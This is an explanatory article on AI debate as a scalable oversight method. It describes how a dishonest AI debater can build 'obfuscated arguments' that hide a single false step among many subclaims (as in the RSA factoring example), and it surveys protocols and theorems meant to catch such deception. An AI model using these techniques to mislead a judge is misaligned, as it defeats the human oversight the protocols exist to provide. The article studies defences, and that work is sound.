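Another reader suggested that each debater write out a complete argument in advance, in language the judge could understand. During the debate, the honest debater could quote any passage that lacked support, and the opponent would have to produce the supporting sentences. Barnes agreed that this would work and thought it was close to how people would run debate in practice. But the debaters would have to be able to write out the whole argument, which again limits the method to MA.

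MA is still a large class by human standards, because a polynomial-length argument could have billions of steps, far more than a person could read.

Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with pointing out, years before the 2020 debates, that the best play in a debate might take too much computation.

### When the debaters' answer is "I don't know"

The comparison with MA treats debaters as computers with a time limit and leaves out how a trained model can get an answer right without having a long argument for it. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds this to the theory by modeling the debaters' intuition as coming from a separate source.

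In complexity theory, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers a question in a single step. The 2024 model has two oracles. One represents human judgement, and the other, which both debaters can consult, represents the heuristics they have learned in training. Either oracle may return yes, no or "I don't know". The debaters' oracle can answer every question that the human one can, and some others.

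The model assumes that each answer from the debaters' oracle has a longer justification in steps that people can judge. The post defends a version of this assumption with the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If human judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, the system's reasoning should have a human-readable version. But a polynomial slowdown can be enormous. An AI system may answer at once using a heuristic learned from its whole training set, while a step-by-step justification might be as long as the training set.

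Recursive debate is supposed to let debaters avoid writing out that justification in full. Suppose a debater's reasoning takes 1,000 steps. Each step relies on one answer from the debaters' oracle, and each answer would take 1,000 human-readable steps to justify, so the full argument has a million steps. In a recursive debate, the first debater writes out the 1,000 steps, and the opponent disputes one. The first debater then writes out the 1,000 steps that justify it, the opponent disputes one of those, and the judge checks it. The first debater has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. With five levels of 1,000 steps each, the debater would write 5,000 steps instead of 10¹⁵.

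A dishonest debater can defeat this by choosing a line of reasoning that depends only on questions the oracle can't answer. The oracle returns "I don't know" 1,000 times, and each time the debater writes down "yes" or "no" as though the oracle had answered. Perhaps only one of these 1,000 answers is wrong. The opponent gets "I don't know" from the same oracle every time, so it can't tell which answer to dispute. To find the wrong one, it would have to work through all the justifications, which would again take a million steps.

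In the RSA example, the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into intervals and writes, for each interval, that the oracle has found no prime factor in it. Each interval very likely contains none, but the debater is dishonest in claiming to know this. The oracle has made no such finding, since the debaters have no quick way to tell whether an interval contains a factor.

In the model, debaters can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where, because their shared heuristics let them answer the main question but not the subquestions into which the dishonest debater has divided it. Whether the problem arises depends on how the argument is divided as well as on how hard the original question is. For example, whether a number is prime is an easy question, but the dishonest debater makes it hard by turning it into many questions about factors.

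It matters that the two debaters have the same heuristics. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if the first debater knew where the flaw was and the second did not. Irving replied that their theory assumes similar debaters, as when both are copies of one model. If the first debater were a much stronger model, it could make arguments that it could navigate but its opponent could not. Using copies guards against this but does not help with an obfuscated argument, because if one debater doesn't know where the error is, its copy won't either.

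### How common such arguments are

RSA-2048 is an unusually good case for the dishonest debater, and it is unclear how many other questions resemble it. In a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Barnes noted that obfuscated arguments have a quite constrained structure, because the debater has to spread the chance of error over many different steps. This is easy with factors, but Barnes thought it plausible that it is often hard and that people could tell when it is hard. One way to find out would be to try to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing itself and see whether anything prevents it.

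By 2025, Barnes thought the recipe might fail for many claims because of how the debaters' knowledge fits together. The logical version suggests how this could happen. It needs the honest debater's choice at every fork to be close to an independent coin toss, but what a physicist believes about one part of a problem usually bears on the other parts. If that let the honest debater pick the right branch 70% of the time, they would find the error in a ten-level tree in about one debate in 35, compared with one in 1,024 by guessing. That is still rare, but a small advantage at each fork compounds quickly, so a dishonest debater would have to avoid giving any.

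A separate hope is that honest debaters can usually win with a short, stable argument, even if obfuscated arguments are easy to make. Barnes thought exceptions were easy to find, and cited Christiano's example of translation learned without parallel texts. A model can learn to translate between two languages by reading a great deal of text in each and picking up how words are used, without any translated examples. Suppose the judge doesn't know one of the languages and asks why a certain word means "harvest". The model's answer may rest on faint patterns across millions of sentences. The answer may well be right, but the model can't support it with a short argument.

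Barnes had used much the same example in the 2024 comment to make nearly the opposite point. A lie about a translation might be hard to keep consistent, even though translation looked like one of the worst cases for debate. A debater who claims that the word for "harvest" means "wedding" has to make sense of every other sentence in which the word appears, and would probably soon run into contradictions. So the honest debater may struggle to prove the truth about a translation, while the dishonest debater also struggles to hide a lie. The example is evidence against relying on short honest arguments, but it doesn't support the idea that the dishonest recipe works everywhere.

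In his reply to the 2024 comment, Irving distinguished weak obfuscation, which is probably common, from the RSA kind. A debater asked for the best plan for a delivery fleet may offer the best it has found so far, knowing that more work would turn up a better one. The same is true of almost any request to find the best of something. But an opponent with more computing power can usually find the better plan and win. Developers could run the debate twice, giving each side the extra computing power in turn, and see whether the answer changes.

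Extra effort on RSA-2048 brings no such gradual return. Irving described "an extremely wide gap between nothing and finding a prime factor". A debater who has done a tenth of the work has no part of a factor, or even a good idea of which half of the range to search. Irving thought that to show obfuscation is manageable, researchers would have to show that gaps this wide occur only in problems with further structure that a debate protocol could exploit. Neither Irving nor Barnes claimed to have shown this.

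Some obfuscation may arise without anyone deliberately constructing it. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, and the programmer probably doesn't know where they are any better than the reviewer does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest obfuscation is a likely "attractor state" in some settings, meaning debaters will tend to drift into it. Their evidence is that it arose without prompting in the 2020 debates, but those were too informal to show how strongly training would push AI systems towards it.

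Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, has proposed a way to measure how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. The debaters, but not the judge, see a textbook's proof of theorem X, and they debate whether it uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking its steps won't show whether the textbook's proof uses Y. The debaters have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose, much as they might have to argue about which experiment a researcher should run next. Pfau thought it unclear what would count as independent evidence here.

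## Debate rules designed to withstand obfuscated arguments

Since 2020, researchers have tried to defeat obfuscated arguments by changing what the debaters must do, while the judge still rules on one small step. They want a set of debate rules, or *protocol*, to have both *completeness*, meaning that an honest debater with a true claim can win, and *soundness*, meaning that a false claim loses to a competent opponent. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a judge who rejected every argument would never accept a false one. It is harder to reject obfuscated arguments without also rejecting the long honest arguments that look like them.

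### Writing the whole argument down

The simplest remedy is to ban arguments that nobody has written out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) requires the first debater to write out the entire argument in steps that people could judge. The opponent names one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A dishonest debater therefore cannot hide an error in a part of the argument that exists only in outline. The opponent can find the first false step by reading the argument through, which takes about as long as writing it.

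The protocol is "doubly efficient" because neither the honest debater nor the judge has to do much work. If people could check an answer unaided in T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T operations, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements is small and does not grow with T.

One of the paper's examples is a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher asks an AI system to find the relevant trials, discard any with clear flaws and combine the rest. People will disagree about which flaws are clear, so a second version of the protocol lets the debater give a probability, such as a 75% chance that a person would call a certain trial flawed. If the opponent disputes this, developers put that one question to a sample of raters and check whether about 75% agree.

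This version requires more work when small errors in the probabilities can change the final answer. In the theorem, K measures this sensitivity, and both the honest debater's work and the number of human judgements grow with K². K is low for an average over many people's answers, which one wrong answer barely changes, but very high for whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, which one wrong answer reverses. Once K reaches about the square root of T, the judge has to make about T judgements, so the debate no longer reduces the judge's work.

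Even with a low K, the debater has to write out the whole argument. In the code-review example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. Recursive debate was attractive because it avoided this work.

### Testing whether a debater knows what it claims to know

A debater who builds an obfuscated argument has to pretend to know the answers to many subquestions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to expose the pretence:

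1. The first debater writes an argument that relies on its answers to a set of subquestions.
2. The opponent may dispute one of those answers, as usual. Or it may make up a new question of the same kind, built around an answer that it already knows. This hidden answer is a *trapdoor*.
3. If the opponent makes up a question, it puts the question to a fresh copy of the first debater that has not seen the debate.
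4. If the copy fails to answer, the opponent may continue the debate on the new question, where it can prove the right answer. If the copy succeeds, the opponent has to go back and dispute a step of the original argument.

The opponent can challenge the factoring argument by multiplying two large primes it chose and asking the copy which range contains a factor of the product. A debater who could answer such questions about RSA-2048 should also be able to answer them about this number.

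For this to work in general, the opponent must be able to make up questions with known answers, and the copy must be unable to tell them from the questions that arise in real debates. The opponent can't always make up such questions, as an example with a cryptographic hash function shows. Such a function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the only practical way to get a particular output is to keep trying inputs. Suppose each subquestion gives a string x and asks whether there is a string w such that hashing the two together produces all zeros. Anyone can check a proposed w quickly. But to make up a test question, the opponent would need an x together with a w that works, and finding even one such pair is infeasible, since it would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts with a 256-bit output. A dishonest debater could therefore base an argument on these subquestions, and the opponent would have no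 way to make up similar ones to test it.

A slightly different puzzle does allow a trapdoor. If the question supplies both x and a target output y, the opponent can choose x and w at random, hash them, and use the result as y. The post suggests that the freedom to choose the output may make the difference, but it gives no general rule. One candidate rule required each kind of question to come up about as often as its opposite. The opponent could then pick a question and a possible answer at random, and keep whichever version the answer satisfied. But the opposite of an easy question can be very hard. For example, a computer can quickly tell whether a road map has a route between two towns shorter than a given length, but there is no known fast way to tell whether it has a longer one that never passes through the same town twice.

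The dishonest debater also has a simpler way to escape. A reader asked why the fresh copy couldn't just say "I don't know". That answer would count against the debater only if the test question were known to be about as hard as the ones in the debate, and the researchers conceded that they did not know how to state such an assumption in a useful form. They replied, "We don't know how to make this particular protocol go through", and promised a better one.

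### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving presented a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the error. One debater, the *prover*, answers the question and defends the answer. The other, the *estimator*, only says how likely each of the prover's claims is to be true. The main theorem in the first version of the paper contained an error, which came from the way it defined a stable argument. Three researchers who had since joined the project, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. In that version, a debate goes like this:

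1. The prover states whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. It has to cover every combination of true and false, so it can say, for instance, that exactly one of them is false.
4. An agreed rule works out what these probabilities imply for the claim above. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
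5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat the process from step 2 with that subclaim.
6. When the debaters reach a claim small enough to check, the prover again says whether the estimator's figure is too high or too low. The judge rules on the claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the figure was from the ruling.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. If the estimator assigned a claim a probability of 90% but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%, a prover who said "too high" gains 0.3 times that round's stake.

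The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, where ρ is a number greater than 1 that developers choose, and reach 1 for the judge's ruling. The prover also has a chance of a reward at the start, worth 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels of splitting. That chance equals the probability the estimator gave to the prover's answer. With ρ = 4 and one level of splitting, the starting reward is 1/16, and the stakes are 1/4 for the consistency check and 1 for the ruling.

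Suppose the prover defends a false claim using 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, the opponent had to choose one subclaim to attack and would nearly always choose a true one. The estimator can instead give the main claim a 0% probability of being true and say that exactly one subclaim is false, with each having a 1/q, or 1%, chance of being the false one. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the consistency check.

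The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether the estimator's 99% is too high or too low. If it says "too low", the judge finds the subclaim true 99 times in 100, and the prover gains 0.01 each time. The other time, the judge finds it false and the prover loses 0.99, so on average the prover gains nothing. If the prover had hidden the error among another 100 subclaims one level down, the estimator's figures there would be off by only about 1/q², or 0.01%.

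The estimator needs to be able to describe combinations of subclaims. If it had treated them as independent, each with a 99% chance of being true, it would have implied about a 37% chance that all of them were true. That would contradict the 0% it gave the main claim, and the prover could exploit the contradiction.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The soundness theorem extends this from a single hidden error to any strategy the prover might use. It says that for every prover there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

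(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that a larger estimator can make as small as desired. The completeness theorem says that an honest prover can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, provided that it can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable argument. So a prover that is right on 80% of questions can be held to about 80% of what a fully honest one could earn. Training for a higher payoff should therefore favour correct answers.

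The soundness proof shows that an estimator can produce probabilities that a given prover can't distinguish from the truth. The proof starts with an estimator that assigns every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever the prover's strategy can be used to detect a pattern in the estimator's errors, the proof adjusts the probabilities to remove it. The number of adjustments is limited, so the final estimator is not too large.

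But each adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has, so developers can't build the estimator this way. The proof shows only that such an estimator exists, and training would have to find it. The estimator's size also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, because it has to consider every combination of answers. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10¹⁸ for twenty. The paper describes the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but that is true only if the prover splits each claim into a few subclaims.

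### Why honest provers need stable arguments

If the same 100 subclaims are all true and the prover knows it, a dishonest estimator can still give the same figures as before, 0% for the main claim and 99% for each subclaim, and they are still consistent. Whichever subclaim the prover picks, it gains 0.01 when the judge rules. If ρ is 4 and the estimator had told the truth, the prover would have had the starting reward of 1/16, or about 0.06. So the estimator does better by lying. The honest prover earns barely more than the dishonest one did, even though its argument was sound, because it is too easy to cast a little doubt on every part of it.

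The lie fails against a different kind of argument. Suppose the claim is that most of 99 published papers support an assumption, and 66 do. To deny the claim consistently, the estimator has to say that at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, which leaves at most 49, too few for a majority. So its probabilities for the 66 papers must be about 26 percentage points too low on average. The prover can pick one of the most underrated papers and gain 0.26 or more, over four times the starting reward. If the estimator tells the truth about the papers, it contradicts its figure for the main claim, and the prover gains 1/4 from the consistency check.

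Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability to capture this difference. Suppose each answer to a subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, and the errors may be linked in any way. The argument is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, the chance that these errors change the answer to the claim that the subclaims support is at most ρ × ε. The argument with 100 necessary subclaims is only 100-stable, because a 1% chance of error in each can be enough to overturn the claim with certainty. The argument from 66 papers is 4-stable. The mistaken version of the definition measured errors in each subclaim's conditional probability given the answers to earlier ones.

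Stability matters only for completeness, because the soundness theorem holds for any argument, including an unstable one made of subclaims that nobody can settle. If a true answer has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it, which is wasteful but does not reward a lie.

The prover needs only one stable argument, even if it could have made many unstable ones. In the code-review example, it could supply so many overlapping tests that the program probably works even if the estimator doubts each test a little. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved in 2025 that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They used John von Neumann's idea for building reliable machines from unreliable parts, which is to have several parts do the same job and take a majority vote. If three pieces of evidence each have a 10% chance of misleading, and their errors are independent,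 a majority will mislead only 2.8% of the time. If all three depend on the same faulty instrument, the figure is still 10%. The protocol doesn't check whether the errors are independent.

### Choosing a subclaim by its influence

A 2026 protocol by Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen handles the same class of problems more simply. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the opponent doesn't estimate any probabilities. It works out how much the claim depends on each subclaim, and uses this to decide where to look:

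1. The first debater splits its claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. These answers have to imply the claim.
2. The opponent calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in the answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, ρ, the first debater loses.
3. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with a higher chance for those that matter more. The first debater has to defend its answer to that subclaim in the next round.
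4. After d rounds, the judge checks the step that remains. The first debater wins if its answer to that step is right.

To calculate an argument's *sensitivity*, the opponent gives each subclaim a weight, such that any set of errors that would overturn the claim weighs at least 1 in total. The sensitivity, technically called fractional block sensitivity, is the smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims under this condition. An argument is ρ-stable exactly when its sensitivity is at most ρ.

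In the example of the 99 papers, 17 errors among the 66 favourable ones would overturn the majority. Each of the 66 therefore needs a weight of only 1/17, and the sensitivity is the total, 66/17, or about 4. If the first debater says only 50 papers are favourable, a single error would overturn the majority, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. For the same reason, a claim that requires all n of its subclaims to be true (a logical AND) has a sensitivity of n.

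| What the first debater says | Errors that would overturn the claim | Sensitivity | Chance of picking an error if the claim is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66 of 99 papers support it | 17 | about 4 | at least 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| All n subclaims are true | 1 | n | at least 1/n |

The last column follows from the weights. If the claim is false, some of the first debater's answers must be wrong, because correct answers would not imply a false claim. Correcting the wrong answers would overturn the claim, so their weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the answers add up to at most ρ. An opponent who picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one with a wrong answer.

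The first debater then has a false answer to defend in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the chance that the opponent has followed the error all the way down is at least

(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ^(−d).

With a limit of 4 and five rounds, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim. About 4,700 runs would catch a false claim with 99% probability, while the full tree has about 9.5 billion steps if each claim has 99 subclaims. An honest debater who knows the answers and keeps the sensitivity below the limit never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject a claim, provided the judge ruled correctly. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if its only access to human judges is through their answers to questions.

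Unlike in the 2018 theorem, the opponent needs only to understand how the argument fits together and never has to know which answers are wrong.

### How the guarantee improved

Prover-estimator debate's guarantee of honesty holds at what game theorists call a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response. The prover commits first. For each dishonest prover there is an estimator that limits its payoff, but different provers may require different estimators, so during training developers would have to update the estimator several times for each change to the prover. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a prover could do well overall while giving a false answer to a particular question.

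In the 2026 protocol, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that each debater does best by following the honest procedure whatever the other does. The opponent uses the same procedure against every first debater, and the ρ^(−d) chance of catching a false answer applies to each question separately. The opponent also no longer needs a table of every combination of answers, so a claim can have 99 subclaims without requiring an unmanageable amount of computation. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable and tractable, which is plausible, but their paper is theoretical and does not test it.

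Neither protocol makes every narrow split safe. A claim that rests on two necessary subclaims has a sensitivity of only 2, so under a limit of 4, a dishonest debater could split claims in two repeatedly without breaking the rule. After twenty rounds, the chance of catching the error is about one in a million, no better than random guessing. Developers therefore also have to limit the depth of the debate. The relevant measure of an argument is the product of its sensitivities over all levels, which for a conjunctive argument equals the number of steps, however the debater arranges them.

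### Barnes's objection

Barnes praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In comments on the 2025 post, Barnes said the stability condition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Many honest arguments have this form. "I don't think this protocol solves the examples given in the original post", Barnes wrote.

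Barnes and Christiano originally posed the problem as how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. Barnes had never claimed that soundness was impossible, since a judge could always ignore any argument that might be obfuscated. In this view, the new rules give a precise way to ignore such arguments but don't show how to trust the honest ones among them.

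Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment and added that a question needs more than a stable and reasonably compact argument, because the prover must also be able to answer the subclaims. Without that condition, one could use algebra to rewrite a problem so that it has any amount of redundant evidence. The rewritten argument would be stable, but the prover couldn't answer the questions in it.

Jacob Pfau was less ready to accept that the result should change so little. He asked whether Barnes had known all along that the difficulty lay in completeness, in which case the result might still be news to most people who had heard of obfuscated arguments. He also asked whether the theorem is too weak to be useful, because it shows only that a good estimator exists. Barnes said yes to the first question and did not address the second. Pfau thinks the practical question is how many resources it takes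 to make models more reliable through debate. He expects language models to apply much of what they learn on checkable tasks to looser questions, such as which experiment to run next, so debate would need only to improve on that.

Barnes is right about what the protocols do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments when both are unstable, and that it will reject some correct answers even when both debaters know those answers are correct. The 2026 protocol applies to the same class of problems, so the objection applies to it too. The objection is weaker for short arguments. Under the 2026 rules, developers could set the limit at 30 and accept a conjunctive argument with 30 steps. But they would have to run the debate more than 100 times to be 99% sure of catching an error, when the judge could have checked all 30 steps instead.

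How much this matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most relevant questions fall into one of two groups. Mathematical claims depend on every step, but debaters could prove them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Scientific claims usually rest on many noisy observations, and debaters could use prover-estimator debate for those. If most questions did fit these groups, the two methods would resolve much of the difficulty. But a long chain of reasoning about what an experiment implies could fit neither group, since no computer can check it and every step may still be necessary.

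Barnes would prefer a protocol that uses what the debaters know. Debaters could spot a false lemma in a proof about primality testing, for example, but not the false range in the factoring argument. A protocol that detected this difference would let people trust some arguments that are long and unstable. Li and colleagues likewise ask whether the opponent's ability to solve the same problems as the first debater could help, but they do not offer a way to use it.

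### What the judge still has to decide

All these protocols assume that someone can judge the last step correctly. The judge also has to decide whether the subclaims, if true, would support the claim. In the 2025 description of prover-estimator debate, the judge does this in every round by saying whether the estimator's new probabilities fit its earlier one. The 2026 protocol uses a simple rule that everyone accepts at the start, such as "the assumption is justified if most correct, published papers support it". The opponent can calculate how sensitive that rule is to errors, but people still have to decide whether it is a good rule and check that the subclaims are of the kind it requires.

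Repeating a debate does not help if judges make the same mistake every time. A reader asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. Irving replied that debate is a faster way to get the result of checking every step of the argument, so if biased judges would reach the wrong answer by doing that, debate may reach it too. He was particularly concerned about AI systems doing safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

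The independence of evidence may be the hardest thing for a judge to assess. In the iceberg debate, an argument from forces and an argument from energy look like separate lines of evidence, but both might assume that the air bubble weighs nothing, and a judge who knew little physics might not notice. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a person shown three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

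## What a smarter judge changes in the mathematics

Every protocol described so far needs a judge who rules correctly on small steps, and a more intelligent judge would presumably do this better. How much this helps depends on what the extra intelligence improves. A judge who works twice as fast gains very little against a long obfuscated argument, but one who knows a theorem that replaces most of the honest argument can settle the dispute.

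### A limit on what checking can achieve

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* includes a theorem about anyone who judges an argument by checking its steps. Take a decomposition tree with d levels and a true conclusion, in which every claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ (the measure, from the last section, of how easily hidden errors in the subclaims can overturn a claim). A checker may check m steps, and may choose each one after seeing the results of earlier checks. Then for any method the checker might use, there is a flawed version of the tree, with a false conclusion, for which

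|P(checker accepts the sound tree) − P(checker accepts the flawed tree)| ≤ m × ρ^(−d).

A difference of 1 means the checker always tells the two trees apart, and a difference of 0 means the checks did not affect the verdict. To be right at least 90% of the time about each tree, the checker needs a difference of 0.8, and so at least 0.8 × ρ^d checks.

Most of the assumptions favour the checker. The second debater is honest and works with the judge as one team. The team sees the whole tree at once, and can question the first debater and think between checks as much as it likes. The theorem limits only the number of checks, so it already allows for unlimited cleverness in deciding what to check next.

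Two other assumptions make the checker's task harder. The first is that each step is a different question. If a claim rested on a hundred copies of one question, a single check would settle them all. The second is that human judgement is again a black box whose answers count as correct, so nobody can work out the answer to one step from the answers to others.

The proof is easiest to see for a conjunctive argument. Suppose it has 1,000 necessary steps and the checker looks at 50. The average step then has a 5% chance of being checked, so at least one step has a chance of 5% or less. Suppose the only error is in that step. Unless the checker looks at it, they see the same thing as in the sound argument and reach the same verdict.

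Overturning a stable argument takes several errors, so the proof assumes a group of hidden ones. In the example where 66 of 99 papers support a claim, the errors are in the 17 favourable papers that the checker is least likely to read. A single check lands on one of them at most 17/66, or 26%, of the time. With a second level, each paper is sound only if most of its 99 findings are, and 66 of them are. Overturning a paper takes 17 false findings, and overturning the claim takes 17 such papers. A single check of a finding then hits a false one at most 26% of 26% of the time, or 6.6%. Every further level multiplies the chance by another 26%, which produces the factor ρ^(−d).

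The theorem describes a worst case, in which the error is always where the checker is least likely to look. A checker with good hunches about where mistakes tend to be could do better on ordinary arguments. The worst case is more realistic for obfuscated arguments, because the dishonest debater looks for subclaims that no one can judge with confidence.

The theorem also concerns one given tree. Li and colleagues describe it more broadly in their introduction, as a limit that applies when even the best way of breaking down a claim has sensitivity ρ at every level. But the best breakdown a judge can follow depends on what the judge understands, so a different judge may be able to use a different tree.

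*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies a single AI system that has to convince a verifier without an opponent, and shows how much the verifier's work depends on the black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box being right, the verifier may have to check every answer, as Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved. If the result would still be right with a small share of wrong answers, spot checks are enough, and the number needed depends on that share, not on the length of the computation. If the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern (a polynomial of low degree), one query is enough to catch a cheating system with limited computing power, even when the result depends on every answer. The pattern links the answers, so a lie about one makes many others wrong.

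Human judgement follows no known formula of this kind. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the methods for opening the box would work here, since one would have to "read the code" behind a person's judgements. But people who know a subject understand the connections between many of its questions, and the theorem does not take that knowledge into account.

### Speed and step size

A smarter judge might do more checks in an hour, follow larger steps, make fewer mistakes, bring richer concepts to the subject, or have a better sense of which arguments to distrust. The bound covers only the first two improvements. Faster checking raises m, and larger steps lower d.

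Some invented numbers illustrate the effects of speed and step size. Suppose an obfuscated argument is twenty levels deep and every claim depends on two necessary subclaims, giving 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 steps. Exactly one step is false, and nobody has any idea which. An ordinary judge has time for 1,000 checks.

| Judge | Original steps covered | Chance of finding the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 0.095% |
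| Twice as fast | 2,000 | 0.19% |
| Takes in steps eight times larger | 8,000 | 0.76% |
| Both improvements | 16,000 | 1.5% |
| Both improvements, four more levels | 16,000 | 0.095% |

If each step is eight times larger, the tree has three fewer levels, because 2³ = 8. A judge with both improvements covers sixteen times as much of the argument but still misses the flaw more than 98% of the time. The dishonest debater can cancel both gains by adding four levels, which makes the argument sixteen times longer. In the logical recipe for obfuscated arguments, this requires four more propositions.

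log_ρ(k) extra levels cancel a k-fold gain. Ten extra levels cancel a thousandfold gain when ρ = 2, and five do when ρ = 4.

The extra levels help the dishonest debater only if they come before the point at which the smarter judge can rule, because splitting a claim that this judge can already check achieves nothing. So the debater has to add substance to the argument, which is easy in some subjects and perhaps impossible in others. In the factoring example, the debater would only need to start with a number whose two prime factors are each four binary digits longer, which adds just two or three decimal digits to the number itself. With a question about one iceberg, the debater may run out of plausible claims to add.

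Extra checks help more when the argument is stable. Suppose that each claim has 99 subclaims and a sensitivity of 4. A judge who can make sixteen times as many checks can then handle two more levels, because 4² = 16, which multiplies the number of steps by 99², or about 9,800. With a conjunctive argument, the same gain lets the judge handle only sixteen times as many steps. A faster judge therefore extends debate mostly for stable arguments, where it already works.

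### When the argument has a fixed length

The dishonest debater can't always make the argument longer. A code change has a fixed number of lines, a published proof has a fixed number of pages, and developers can limit a debate's depth in its rules. In such cases the debater can't cancel the judge's gain by lengthening the argument, so a small gain can decide the outcome.

If an argument has 1,500 necessary steps and one of them is false, a judge who can check 1,000 steps finds the error 67% of the time. A judge who is twice as fast checks the whole argument and always finds the error. Doubling the judge's speed adds 33 percentage points here, compared with about a tenth of a point in the million-step example. With only 500 steps, both judges would check everything, and the faster one would only finish sooner.

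Speed therefore decides the outcome only for arguments that are too long for the ordinary judge but not for the more capable one. For conjunctive binary trees, each doubling of what a judge can check widens this range by one level. It is an open question how many important arguments fall within it. If the arguments that AI systems produce grow from hundreds of steps to millions within a few years, they will be in this range only briefly. But if most arguments about alignment research need a few thousand steps, a judge with twice the capacity could make a great difference.

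This bears on the threshold of judging ability that Irving and colleagues had in mind in 2018. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggested that debate may act as an amplifier, improving the verdicts of judges above the threshold and worsening the biases of those below it. The paper offered this only as an intuition, and allowed that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges would fall short on many of them. The arithmetic supports this caveat, because the threshold is fairly sharp for an argument of fixed length but rises with the argument's length. A judge well above the threshold for a thousand steps can be far below it for a million.

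### Fewer mistakes per step

The bound assumes the judge's answers are correct, so it leaves out a benefit of greater accuracy that compounds with each step. Suppose an honest argument has 30 steps, all true, and the judge checks each one. A judge who is right about 99% of steps has a 74% chance of passing all 30, while one who is right about 99.9% has a 97% chance. If developers want sound arguments to pass at least 90% of the time, the 99% judge can handle about 10 steps and the 99.9% judge about 105.

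A more accurate judge does not help when a single error that nobody can find invalidates the argument. Buhl and colleagues list good human input and stability as separate assumptions in their safety case, and greater accuracy helps only with the first.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who makes mistakes while questioning a single AI system. In one example, a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule meets all of its 100 requirements. The organiser checks requirements at random, rejects the schedule if a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed to reduce the risk of accepting a faulty schedule to 5%. If one requirement is violated, a random check has a 1% chance of landing on it, so an organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly needs more than 300 passed checks before accepting the schedule.

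Their formula puts the exact number at 332, and an organiser who never made a mistake would still need 299. So accuracy hardly reduces the number of checks. What it changes is the fate of a sound schedule. At 90% accuracy, the chance of getting through 332 checks without a mistake is practically zero. At 99.9%, which takes 299 checks, it is 74%. (With only 100 requirements one would simply go through the list. Random checks are for lists too long for that.)

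In Zhang and colleagues' model, accuracy also depends on the size of the step. The chance that a person carries out a check correctly is

f(effort, expertise) × e^(−load / r(expertise)),

where the load is how much the person has to read and keep in mind, and both f and r rise with expertise or at least do not fall. A larger r lets a person carry a larger load with the same accuracy, so expertise makes larger steps possible.

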